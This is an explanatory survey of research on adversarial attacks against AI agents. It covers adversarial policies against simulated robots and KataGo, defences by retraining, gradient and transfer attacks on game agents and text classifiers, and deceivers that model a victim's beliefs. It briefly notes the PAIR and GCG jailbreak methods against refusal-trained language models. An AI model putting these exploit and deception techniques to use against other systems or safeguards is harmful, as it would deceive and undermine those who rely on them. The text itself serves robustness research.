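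In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker won 86% of matches without standing up, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In a penalty shootout, the adversary also won from the ground, and it did better than normal opponents against the median victim.

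In sumo, a player that falls first loses, so lying down doesn't work. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of matches, less often than the best normal opponents did.

Strange behavior alone was not enough to beat these victims in sumo or You Shall Not Pass. Gleave and colleagues tested two other strange opponents, one that moved at random and one that lay limp, and both won less than 1% of matches in those games. In the penalty shootout they won 30 to 50%, so some of the adversary's success there probably needed no special skill.

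In a second test, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed, typical starting position. This raised a normal blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%, but against the adversary, the blinded runner won 99% of matches. The adversary was therefore winning through what the runner saw, not by getting in its way. The runner would have been better off knowing less about this opponent, whereas for an ideal reasoner free information never has negative value.

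The adversary did much worse in a version of sumo with four-legged bodies, where the victim observes 15 numbers describing its opponent's joints instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues take this as evidence that a victim is easier to attack when the deceiver controls more of what the victim observes. But the two kinds of body differ in other ways, including how easily they fall over, so the comparison is at most weak evidence.

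### Beating a superhuman Go program

The robots were not very good at their games, and a stronger player might have had fewer weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of search steps per move is called the number of visits. The researchers estimated that KataGo plays at the level of a weak professional without any search and is superhuman beyond about 128 visits.

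Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

The same attack on the patched program produced a different adversary. The new adversary builds a small group of stones that looks doomed and lures KataGo into surrounding it, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. It then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A person with a few months of experience could have found the moves that save the ring.

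This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. Against the unpatched version, it won 97% of games at 4,096 visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move even on an expensive home computer. More search makes KataGo harder to exploit, but when the researchers gave it a billion visits on each of five positions from lost games, it chose a losing move every time.

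The cyclic adversary loses to amateurs at Go, and it ranked at about the level of a novice when the researchers let the public play it on a Go server for a month. They cite this as evidence that it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by being better at Go.

Training the adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is a day's work for one V100, a graphics processor common in machine learning. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of KataGo's training compute. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later revised the estimate of KataGo's compute upwards, which lowers the share to 10%. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with about half as much compute, already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

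### What the adversary could query

The Go adversary had more access than the robots' adversary, which saw only actions. Wang and colleagues call this access grey-box. The attacker may run KataGo's network on any position, including positions that have not come up in the game, but can't read the weights or compute gradients through them. For each position, the network's policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and its value head estimates the chance of winning.

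The adversary uses this access in its search. When the search reaches a position where KataGo would be to move, the adversary runs KataGo's network on that position and samples a move from the policy head. An ordinary Go program would use its own network here, and so model its opponent as playing the way it does. Using KataGo's network lets the adversary search for moves that are good against KataGo in particular. It does this during both training and matches, with 600 visits for each of its own moves.

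The sampled moves are those of KataGo without search. When KataGo does search, it plays better than the adversary's model of it, and the adversary sometimes loses a won position by failing to predict a defense. Wang and colleagues also built a version that simulates the victim's search in full. This version predicts KataGo's moves better, but it multiplies the adversary's computation by the number of visits the victim makes, so they could use it only sparingly.

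The attack also used access to early versions of KataGo and control over its search. A new adversary with random weights would lose almost every game to a superhuman opponent and learn little, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against early, weak versions, which the project publishes, and moved it to stronger ones whenever it won often enough. They could also set how much KataGo searched, from no search up to 131,072 visits. A deceiver that met only the finished program at full strength would have had a harder start.

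With a private copy, the number of games an attacker must play also hardly matters. The cyclic adversary needed about a million training games. The researchers' public bot played a little over 2,300 games in its month on the server, and at that rate a million would take about 36 years. An attacker who trains on their own computers can play without anyone noticing or getting annoyed.

Using the weakness takes far less access than finding it did. Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, even though its search still modelled both as KataGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. One of the researchers, an expert player, did much better after learning the method by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won 14 of 15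 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the method against several more programs. So a deceiver with grey-box access to an open program can find a weakness that others later exploit in closed programs, with ordinary black-box access and no probing.

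Wang and colleagues suggest that the search for the weakness might itself become black-box if the adversary queried a learner model of KataGo instead of KataGo's own network. They did not try this. They expected the learner model to need very many games, since a similar attack on simulated robots had needed tens of millions of time steps just to imitate the victim.

### Retraining the victim

All of these victims were fixed while the adversary trained. An obvious remedy is to train the victim on the games it lost. In one of the first attempts, whose results were typical, Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner against the adversarial blocker, whose win rate dropped from 87% to around 10%. But the runner forgot how to play against a normal blocker. It forgot less when they mixed normal and adversarial opponents, though the normal blocker still won 57% of matches, up from 48% before retraining.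 They then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first one had. Their method was cruder, since they lay on the ground where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging because the retrained runner no longer fell over merely from confusion.

In Go, a patch created a new vulnerability. The hand-written rule about passing stopped KataGo from passing in positions where any move by either side is a mistake. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that set up such positions, and it beat the patched program but lost to the unpatched one.

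In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began retraining it by starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary could hardly win a game. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against retrained networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different cyclic attack.

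Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences. The first was Wu's, after more months of training. The second was an arms race of nine rounds, in each of which the victim trained until it could beat the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the new victim. The third was a new Go program, trained from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and some people suspected that this was why it misjudged large rings. All three defended programs lost to newly trained adversaries. The last column of the table gives the adversary's total training compute, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the victim's.

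| Defended victim | New adversary's attack | Victim's visits | Adversary wins | Compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
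| After nine rounds | cyclic, from a separate run | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's 467% is high mainly because the victim took only 563 GPU-days to train, so it does not show that the defence takes a lot of compute to break. Adapting the old adversary to the transformer took about 410 GPU-days.

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't take one back, because a rule of Go forbids repeating an earlier board position. Unlike the cyclic attack, it doesn't involve rings of stones. When the researchers reported it, Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions, so the retraining probably hadn't created the weakness. Nobody had needed to exploit it while the cyclic attack was easier.

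After each round of the arms race, the victim could beat every adversary from earlier rounds as well as the one it had just trained against, which it usually beat more than 95% of the time with a moderate amount of search. But to win again, new adversaries only had to vary the size of the ring or the stones inside it. A human player would barely notice the difference and would defend in the same way. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the network was learning to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. The defended program also became weaker overall, losing 66% of games against the original KataGo when both used 4,096 visits.

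Search helped the defended program more than it had helped the original. The adversary from the separate run won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and it had stopped improving in training. The last adversary of the arms race overcame the extra search, but it needed five times as much compute. So the defences made an attack require more compute but did not prevent it. The conference version, which Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) published the following year, reaches the same conclusion.

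Similar results have come from outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacks a neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. Retraining the network cut the attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2% but slightly reduced ordinary accuracy. A new attacker, trained from scratch, then found a different weak point.

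Retraining looks better in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which trains a language model to refuse harmful requests by having it play against an attacking model that is also learning. The test used attack methods that adapt their prompts to the defended model. For one of the two language models, PAIR, a black-box method, succeeded on 45% of harmful requests before this training and 7% after it. The success rate of GCG, a white-box method that uses the model's gradients, fell only from 62% to 25%. The training therefore protected the model better against the black-box attack than against the white-box one. Both are established attack methods applied to a new victim, though, and Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that a deceiver trained extensively against this particular model might do better.

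### How fast each side learns

None of these experiments fully removes the assumption that the victim does not adapt to the deceiver. The retrained programs had adapted to earlier deceivers, but they were frozen again while a new one trained, and whichever side had trained last won. For a victim that keeps learning, the important comparison is between how long an exploit lasts and how long it takes to find.

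Suppose that finding an exploit takes 1,000 games against the current victim, and that every update of the victim removes the exploit. If updates come every 5,000 games, the deceiver spends 1,000 games searching and exploits the other 4,000, which is 80%. If they come every 1,200 games, it has 200 games left out of 1,200, or 17%. If they come every 1,000 games, the exploit disappears just as the deceiver finds it. In general, with s games to find an exploit and u games between updates, the share of games exploited is

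1 − s/u, or zero if u is smaller than s

On this account, even a victim that is easy to exploit is protected if it changes before the deceiver has finished learning. When the victim updates every 1,000 games instead of every 5,000, the deceiver goes from doing very well to gaining nothing, although each version of the victim is as weak as before.

The calculation assumes that the deceiver starts from scratch after every update, but the Go adversaries did not. To beat the KataGo network of May 2024, Tseng and colleagues took an adversary trained against a network from a year earlier and trained it for another 293 GPU-days, about 13% of the 2,223 that the original cyclic adversary had taken. If the first exploit in the illustration takes 1,000 games to find, the same ratio means that each later one takes 130.

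| Games between updates | Exploited, starting afresh each time | Exploited, once the first exploit is known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 80% | 97% |
| 1,200 | 17% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 87% |
| 200 | 0% | 35% |
| 130 | 0% | 0% |

The victim now has to update nearly eight times as often to be safe. The figure in the 200-game row applies only if the deceiver learned its first exploit elsewhere, for example on an old frozen copy, because it could never have found that exploit against the changing victim. An outdated copy is therefore useful even if every exploit that works on it has stopped working on the real victim.

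The 13% figure makes retraining look slightly easier than it was, because the older adversary had received extra training after the original attack. A fairer comparison is between two adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained against the same victim, the program defended over nine rounds. One started from the finished cyclic adversary and needed about 210 further GPU-days to reach a 91% win rate at 512 visits. The other started from an early version that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack, and won 81% after about 1,240 further GPU-days. The ratio of about one to six is rough because the researchers stopped the two runs at different levels of success, but it also suggests that adapting a working attack takes much less compute than finding one. Neither adversary did well when the victim used a lot of search.

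After retraining, mostly just the general idea of the attack carries over, and the details can quickly become useless. When Wu added positions from two of the new adversaries to KataGo's training in February 2024, one adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the other's from 91% to zero. The settings used to train the attacker may not carry over either. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained 432 attackers, each with different settings, against each of six defended agents and found little overlap between the settings that worked best on one defence and on another. Those attackers altered the agent's observations rather than playing against it, but a deceiver in a game might also have to search for good settings again after an update.

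The illustration also assumes that every update removes the exploit, which favors the victim. Between August and December 2023, Tseng and colleagues trained one adversary against 17 successive KataGo networks as they came out. KataGo's training included older cyclic positions, but nothing in it responded to this adversary. The adversary beat the December network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits, and it could beat every KataGo network with the same architecture until Wu added this adversary's positions to the training. A victim that learns only to play better Go may thus leave the deceiver's exploit intact for months.

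A victim that trains on an exploit can quickly learn to defend against it. In the first round of the arms race, KataGo's win rate against the original cyclic adversary had levelled off after about 14 GPU-days of training, less than 1% of the compute used to create that adversary. Over the nine rounds, the attacking side used 18 times as much compute as the defending side. This difference would heavily favour a victim that could recognise an attack and retrain during it. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that would update the victim alongside the adversary, but they did not build one. A deceiver with a private copy of the victim could still search for an attack in secret and use it only once it was finished, leaving the victim nothing to learn from until its first real loss. Retraining during an attack might also let the deceiver steer what the victim learns.

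## Reading the victim's weights and internal state

The adversarial policies in Go and the robot games came from trial and error against a frozen program. A deceiver with a copy of the victim's weights can skip many of the trials and calculate which inputs will change the victim's decision. It uses the gradient, which lists the rate at which the victim's output rises or falls as each input changes.

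### What the gradient saves

Take a made-up victim that accepts or declines offers. It describes each offer by three numbers, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the results to get a score. It accepts if the score is above zero. Its weights are (2, −1, 0.5) and the offer is (0.1, 0.4, 0.2), so the score is

2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.1

and the victim declines. In a victim this simple, the slopes are just the weights. A deceiver that has read them raises the first and third inputs and lowers the second. If it moves each by 0.05, the offer becomes (0.15, 0.35, 0.25) and the score becomes

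0.30 − 0.35 + 0.125 = 0.075

so the victim accepts. The deceiver can also work out in advance that anything above about 0.029 per input would have been enough.

A deceiver without the weights can estimate the three slopes with four queries if it can see the victim's scores. It submits the original offer, then three copies with a different input changed slightly in each. Raising the first input by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, so the slope for that input is 2.

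If the victim shows only its decision, the deceiver has to find the points where the decision flips. The victim starts to accept when the first input rises by 0.05, the second falls by 0.1, or the third rises by 0.2. The slopes are inversely proportional to these distances, so their ratio is 20 : −10 : 5, or 2 : −1 : 0.5. If the deceiver starts with a change of 0.4 for each input and then halves the range five times, it needs 20 queries to find all three points to within about 0.01, including the original offer and one wrong guess about which way to move the second input. Some of these trial offers are much stranger than the final one, which could matter if the victim is easily irritated.

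The work required grows with the number of inputs, d. An agent that plays a video game from the last four frames, each 84 by 84 pixels, has 28,224 inputs.

| The deceiver has | Queries for 3 inputs | For d inputs | For 28,224 inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| scores | 4 | d + 1 | 28,225 |
| decisions only | 20 | about 6d | about 180,000 |

With the weights, the deceiver gets all the slopes from one forward pass and one backward pass through its copy of the network, however many inputs there are. In a neural network, the slopes also change from frame to frame, so a deceiver without the weights would have to estimate them again each time. The figures in the table are for the most straightforward method, though. Some black-box attacks never estimate the slopes but search at random for changes that help, which can take far fewer queries.

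Having many inputs also makes the victim easier to fool. If the deceiver moves each input by ε in whichever direction helps it, a linear victim's score changes by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its slopes. With 28,224 inputs and slopes whose absolute values average 0.1, moving each input by only 0.001 shifts the score by about 2.8.

Text needs a slightly different method because a letter can't be changed by a small amount such as 0.05. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which Alon and colleagues cite for white-box deception, uses the gradient to estimate how much replacing any one character with another would increase a classifier's error. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier label a news story about Soweto "Sci/Tech" instead of "World", with 95% confidence. Finding the best single replacement by queries alone means trying them all, which takes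 13,800 queries for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70. The gradient gives only an estimate, but it takes one forward and one backward pass.

### Altering what a game-playing agent sees

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, used the gradient to attack agents that play four Atari games, including Pong and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with three reinforcement learning algorithms, froze them, and then altered the images the agents received. The deceiver controls the victim's view of the game rather than playing against it.

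The change to the image is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where x is the image, θ the weights and y the network's output, which ranks the possible actions. J is a loss that is low when the network strongly favours one action, and ∇ₓ J is the list of its slopes. Adding η to the image moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises J, which pushes the agent away from the action it was about to take. For the made-up victim above, this is the same as moving each input by 0.05 in the helpful direction. There is no answer key in a game, so Huang and colleagues assumed that the agent's favourite action was the right one.

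One of the algorithms, DQN, produces agents that always take the action with the highest estimated value. A tiny change to the image usually leaves that action the same, so the gradient is almost always zero and therefore useless. The researchers instead calculated the gradient as if the agent chose its actions with some randomness, although it still played without any.

With pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, changes of 0.001 often cut an agent's score by half or more. That is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving the altered image in that format erases the change. To use such small changes, a deceiver would therefore need not only the weights but also a way to alter the numbers after the image had been converted for the network. Large changes to a few pixels did even more damage. In Pong, the most effective change of this kind drew a fake ball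 below the real one.

### Attacks that transfer

Huang and colleagues then repeated the attacks without the victim's weights. The deceiver calculated the changes on its own network and used them on the victim. This works because an attack made on one model often works on another trained for the same task, a property called transfer.

The deceiver's model doesn't have to match the victim's exactly, as the made-up victim shows. Suppose the deceiver's model has weights (1.5, −0.8, −0.2). The third weight has the wrong sign, so the deceiver lowers the third input when it should raise it. The victim's score still rises by 0.05 × (2 + 1 − 0.5) = 0.125, to 0.025, and the victim accepts. If instead only the first weight, which matters most, had the wrong sign, the score would have fallen to −0.125.

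In one version of the test, the deceiver's network had the same design and training algorithm as the victim's but started from different random weights. In the other, the deceiver didn't know the victim's training algorithm and used a network trained with a different one. The less the deceiver knew, the weaker the attacks were. But in most games, even the network trained with a different algorithm produced attacks that significantly lowered the victim's score, especially when the deceiver could make larger changes. When attacks changed a few pixels by a lot, having the victim's weights usually made little difference.

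None of these attacks queried the victim, but the deceiver had the game to train on, which gave it valuable information about the victim that the term "black-box" doesn't convey. A deceiver without the game could fit a learner model to the victim's behaviour and calculate the gradient on that model, as *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes.

More recent attacks still lose some strength when transferred from a substitute to the victim. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two reasons. The substitute's gradients may not match the way the victim makes decisions, and the attack may fit peculiarities of the substitute that the victim does not share.

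### An adversary that watches the victim think

An opponent in a game usually can't edit what the victim sees, and it can't calculate a gradient from its own moves to the final score without a formula for the game. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) instead used white-box access to let the adversary watch the victim's internal state during play, and trained the adversary's policy by ordinary reinforcement learning.

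The game was a simulated football match in which each player controls a team of eleven. Each player sees a map of both teams, the ball and the active player at four moments, and chooses among 19 actions. The reward was 1 for scoring a goal, −1 for conceding one, and 0.1 for moving the ball a tenth of the way up the pitch. Casper and colleagues trained 20 victims for 50 million time steps each, half against a simple scripted opponent and half against another trained agent. They then froze the victims and trained four types of adversary against them, which differed only in what they could see.

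| Adversary | What it sees besides the match |
| --- | --- |
| Black-box control | nothing |
| Action and value | the victim's probability for each action, and its estimate of how well it will do |
| Latent | the activity in the last layer of the victim's network |
| Full | all of the above |

The researchers included the victim's action probabilities because they hint at what the victim is about to do. They included the value estimate because it should help the adversary judge its own position, since one side's gain is the other's loss. They included the activity in the last layer because it summarizes in detail how the victim represents the match.

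The adversary received these numbers at every time step, before either side's action took effect. The researchers fed them into the first and last fully connected layers of its network so it could learn both complicated and simple ways to use them. For example, the adversary could estimate its own prospects by reversing the sign of the victim's estimate, which is easiest near the output.

All three white-box adversaries learned faster than the black-box control and were still ahead after 50 million time steps. The two that saw the last layer did best, performing as well after 5 million steps as the control did after 50 million. With 20 victims per type, these results are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006 for the adversary that saw actions and values, and p ≤ 0.00002 for the other two).

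When the adversary could already see the victim's last layer, also showing it the action probabilities and value made little difference. This makes sense, because the victim's network computes both from that layer, so the adversary already had what it needed to work them out.

Reading a victim's internal state in this way requires its weights or a live connection to it. Casper and colleagues point out that a system's developers usually have this access and outside attackers usually don't, so they expect the method to help mainly with finding flaws before release. It is less clear whether the method helps fix them. *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 workshop version of the work by Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman, reports that agents trained against white-box adversaries coped better with changes in their environment. But *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*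 found no clear improvement over training against black-box adversaries.

### When the extra access only saves time

Casper and colleagues describe their white-box adversaries as better in the long run as well as faster. But there is reason to think the difference in performance would eventually disappear. Both players see the same match, s, and the victim is frozen, so its internal state is a fixed function of the match, m(s). An adversary that sees s could in principle learn to compute m(s). The best policy that uses both s and m(s) is therefore no better than the best policy that uses s alone.

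If so, the gap after 50 million steps reflects how hard it is to learn m(s) from scratch, and the black-box adversary might close it with more training or a larger network. The researchers didn't train for longer, so we don't know whether it would. In a second experiment, on a small, old language model, white-box access sped up training, but the black-box attack had caught up by the end.

Theory also suggests that practice can replace knowledge of a fixed victim. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) prove that an attacker who tampers with a victim's observations, actions or rewards can find an optimal attack either by planning or by learning from a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. That number can still be far too large for a deceiver that has to practise on a real victim.

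Internal access can do more than save time if it exposes something the deceiver could never infer from outside. Suppose the victim secretly picks heads or tails with equal chance every round, and the deceiver wins if it guesses correctly. After watching a million rounds, a black-box deceiver still wins only half the time. Reading the action probabilities doesn't help either, since they are always 50/50. But a deceiver that can read the choice before guessing wins every round. The same goes for a hidden hand of cards or the victim's memory of something the deceiver did not see.

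A deceiver gains most from white-box access when the victim has private information or when practice against the victim is hard to get. The football adversaries faced a victim with no private information, and practice in a simulator takes only computer time. If each step had required a match against a person or a closely monitored system, the tenfold reduction in steps could have determined whether the attack was possible.

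### When a gradient attack does worse

A deceiver with white-box access can always ignore the weights and use a black-box attack, so more access can't make its best available attack weaker. But a particular white-box method can easily be worse than a particular black-box one, and this has happened more than once in comparisons on the same victims.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, attacked simulated robots by slightly disturbing their observations. Most earlier attacks of this kind needed the robot's gradients or value estimates, but this one used neither. The adversary treated the frozen robot as part of its environment, as black-box adversarial policies do, and learned by trial and error which disturbances lowered the robot's total reward. The table gives the average reward of robots without special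 defences, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Robot | No attack | Attack that changes each action most | Strongest earlier attack | Learned black-box attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

The earlier attacks could make a robot stop moving, but the learned attack made the ant and cheetah robots go backwards, so their rewards were negative.

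The attack in the third column chooses, at every moment, the disturbance that most changes the robot's next action. That disturbance may not do the most harm over a whole run, since the robot may recover from it. The learned adversary could accept a small effect now to get a larger one later. It also practiced extensively against a victim that never changed, and the researchers report its best result from many settings, as they do for the strongest earlier attack. The experiment shows that a deceiver with plenty of practice can do without the gradient.

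The gradient can also mislead an attacker. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026), the victims are networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. Some were trained in the ordinary way, on the correct labels. Others were trained with reinforcement learning, in which the network picked a label at random according to its own probabilities, with extra random guesses mixed in, and received a reward if the label was right. The researchers then attacked both kinds with projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters a photograph in many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. The table gives the percentage of photographs each network still classified correctly.

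| Attack | Ordinary training | Trained by reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| PGD with the victim's own weights | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD on an ordinary network, then transferred | 5.8% | 8.3% |

The figures for PGD with the victim's own weights suggest that training by reward made the network much more robust, until one looks at the last row. An attacker who never touched the victim's weights, and worked on an ordinary network instead, did far more damage than one who used them. (For ordinary training, the "transferred" attack also came from a network of the ordinary type, so the two figures are naturally close.)

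Zou and colleagues explain the difference by measuring the gradient during the attack. In the ordinary network, each step pointed in much the same direction as the one before. In the network trained by reward, the gradient was much smaller and often pointed against the previous step, so the attack went back and forth without getting far. The reward-trained network still had weak points, and following the ordinary network's smoother gradient led to them.

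A better white-box attack, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, removed most of the apparent protection. Under it, the ordinary network got 15.4% right and the one trained by reward got 16.7%. These victims are classifiers, so the results may not carry over to agents that act over many steps. Still, the failure of one attack with full access is not enough to judge a victim safe. The DQN agents would also have looked safe from gradient attacks if Huang and colleagues had not calculated the gradient differently.

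### When the weights go out of date

In all of these experiments, the victim stayed the same during the attack. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) lists a fixed victim among the usual assumptions of research on adversarial policies, and *SEBA* (2025), which attacks simulated robots that see through a camera, also freezes its victims. If the victim keeps learning, a copy of its weights describes it only as it was when the deceiver made the copy.

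The made-up victim shows what can happen. Suppose that after accepting the altered offer x′ = (0.15, 0.35, 0.25), it finds out that it should have declined, and updates its weights by the rule

w ← w − 0.4x′

The new weights are (1.94, −1.14, 0.4). If the deceiver sends the same altered offer again, the score is −0.008 and the victim declines, although the old copy predicts 0.075. The old copy still gives the right direction for changing each input, but it underestimates the size of the change needed. Moving each input by 0.055 instead of 0.05 gets the original offer accepted again.

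If the deceiver keeps increasing the size of the change just enough to succeed, and the victim keeps learning from each mistake, the third weight turns negative after five mistakes. From then on, the old copy also gives the wrong direction for the third input. It still gives the right direction for the other two, which matter more, but the deceiver needs larger and larger changes, which are easier to notice.

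The transfer of attacks between networks gives some reason to expect old weights to remain useful for a while. Huang and colleagues could attack one network using another that had started from different random weights, and an old copy of the victim is probably more similar to the victim than those networks were to each other. But their victims had not trained on the attack, and a victim that does can quickly learn to resist it, as KataGo did. How soon such training makes an old copy useless is an open question. A deceiver that knows the update rule and sees the same outcomes as the victim can avoid the problem by updating its copy whenever the victim updates.

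A live view of the victim's internal state is always current, but the deceiver may no longer be able to interpret it after the victim has learned more. Action probabilities, such as an 88% chance of a pass, keep their meaning as the victim learns, but the activity inside a layer does not. An adversary that has learned to respond when a certain unit is active will respond wrongly once further training has given that unit a different role. In the football experiment, the adversaries that saw the last layer did better than the one that saw only actions and values, but they might also have more to relearn against a victim that kept learning.

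## Modelling the victim's beliefs

Even without access to the victim's weights, a deceiver can sometimes change the victim's decision by working out what the victim believes and showing it something misleading. This method relies on the victim's usual way of weighing evidence and choosing actions, and leaves it unchanged. A poker bluff works because the rival draws a sensible conclusion from a large bet, so a rival who ignored bets would be harder to bluff.

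### Depth of mentalising

To plan a bluff, the deceiver needs a model of how the victim interprets actions. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other minds theory of mind. An agent's depth of mentalising is the number of levels at which it models others who model it. Alon and colleagues start counting at −1:

- An agent at level −1 has no model of anyone else and simply reacts to what happens.
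- At level 0, an agent assumes that others are at level −1 and works out from their actions what they want.
- At level 1, it assumes that others are at level 0, so it expects them to draw conclusions from what it does.
- At level 2, it assumes that others are at level 1, so it expects them to put on a show.

To turn this into calculations, they use the interactive POMDP, a framework Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes an agent that can't see the true state of the world. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state, revises these probabilities after every observation, and chooses actions by their expected long-run payoff. In the interactive version, the other agent's type, θ, may also be hidden. The type consists of that agent's character, such as what it wants, and its beliefs, which may include beliefs about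 the first agent.

In the games below, the victim updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ ∝ P(action | θ, history) × old belief in θ

A type gains probability if an agent of that type would have been likely to do what the other agent just did. The victim then scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1 across all the types it considers.

A level-0 victim considers only level −1 types. A level-1 opponent picks its actions by predicting what the victim will conclude from them, so to model this opponent fully, the victim would need a model of itself, including the conclusion it is still trying to reach. The framework avoids this circle by letting agents model only shallower agents. Alon and colleagues regard the resulting inability to represent deeper agents as a logical limit that affects every recursive model of other minds.

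A level-0 agent can't represent a deeper opponent's reasoning, but it could still consider a simple type that behaves in the same way, such as one that always opens with a generous offer and then cuts it. The behaviour it can recognise therefore depends on which simple types its designer thought of. Dayan's lecture slides on this work, *Mind Games*, list a "critical dependence" on the level −1 strategy among the lessons.

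### The ultimatum game

Alon and colleagues demonstrate the deception in a 12-round game. In each round, the sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. The receiver can accept the offer or refuse it, in which case neither gets anything.

The receiver is at level 0 and considers three types of sender. One picks its offers at random. The other two, called threshold senders, value only what they keep above a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5. They usually open with an offer close to zero and raise it when the receiver refuses. Once the receiver accepts, they repeat that offer until the game ends.

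The receiver's best response depends on the sender's type. Against a threshold sender, it should refuse low offers until they stop improving. Against a random sender, refusing achieves nothing, so it should accept whatever it gets. A level-1 sender anticipates this and poses as a random sender so that the receiver will stop refusing.

The table shows how one offer changes the receiver's beliefs, calculated from the paper's formulas. It assumes that the receiver initially gives each type the same probability, and that the temperature, which sets how random the choices are, is 0.1 for both the senders and the receiver.

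| Opening offer | Chance that a random sender makes it | Chance that a threshold sender makes it | Receiver's belief that the sender is random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.1% | 63.2% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 9.1% | 8.6% | 35% |
| 0.3 | 9.1% | 3.1% | 59% |
| 0.4 | 9.1% | 1.2% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 0.4% | 91% |

An opening offer of 0.4 makes the receiver fairly sure that the sender is random. The deceiver then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver takes the cut as further evidence that the sender is random, because a threshold sender would have repeated an offer that the receiver had accepted.

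After that, the sender can make the same low offer repeatedly. The chance that a random sender offers 0.1 eleven times in a row is tiny, (1/11)¹¹, but so is the chance of any other particular sequence of eleven offers. Bayes' rule only compares the types on the receiver's list and doesn't test whether any of them explains the offers well, so Alon and colleagues add a separate detection mechanism.

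In all 12 rounds of the simulations, the receiver rated "random" as more probable than either threshold type. On average, a deceiver with a threshold of 0.1 kept 40% more than the receiver expected, and one with a threshold of 0.5 kept 70% more. Such a gap could arise if a sender offered 0.4 once and 0.1 eleven times, and the receiver accepted every offer. The sender would keep 10.5 of the 12 units, 75% more than the roughly 6 units expected by a receiver that assumed random offers, which average 0.5.

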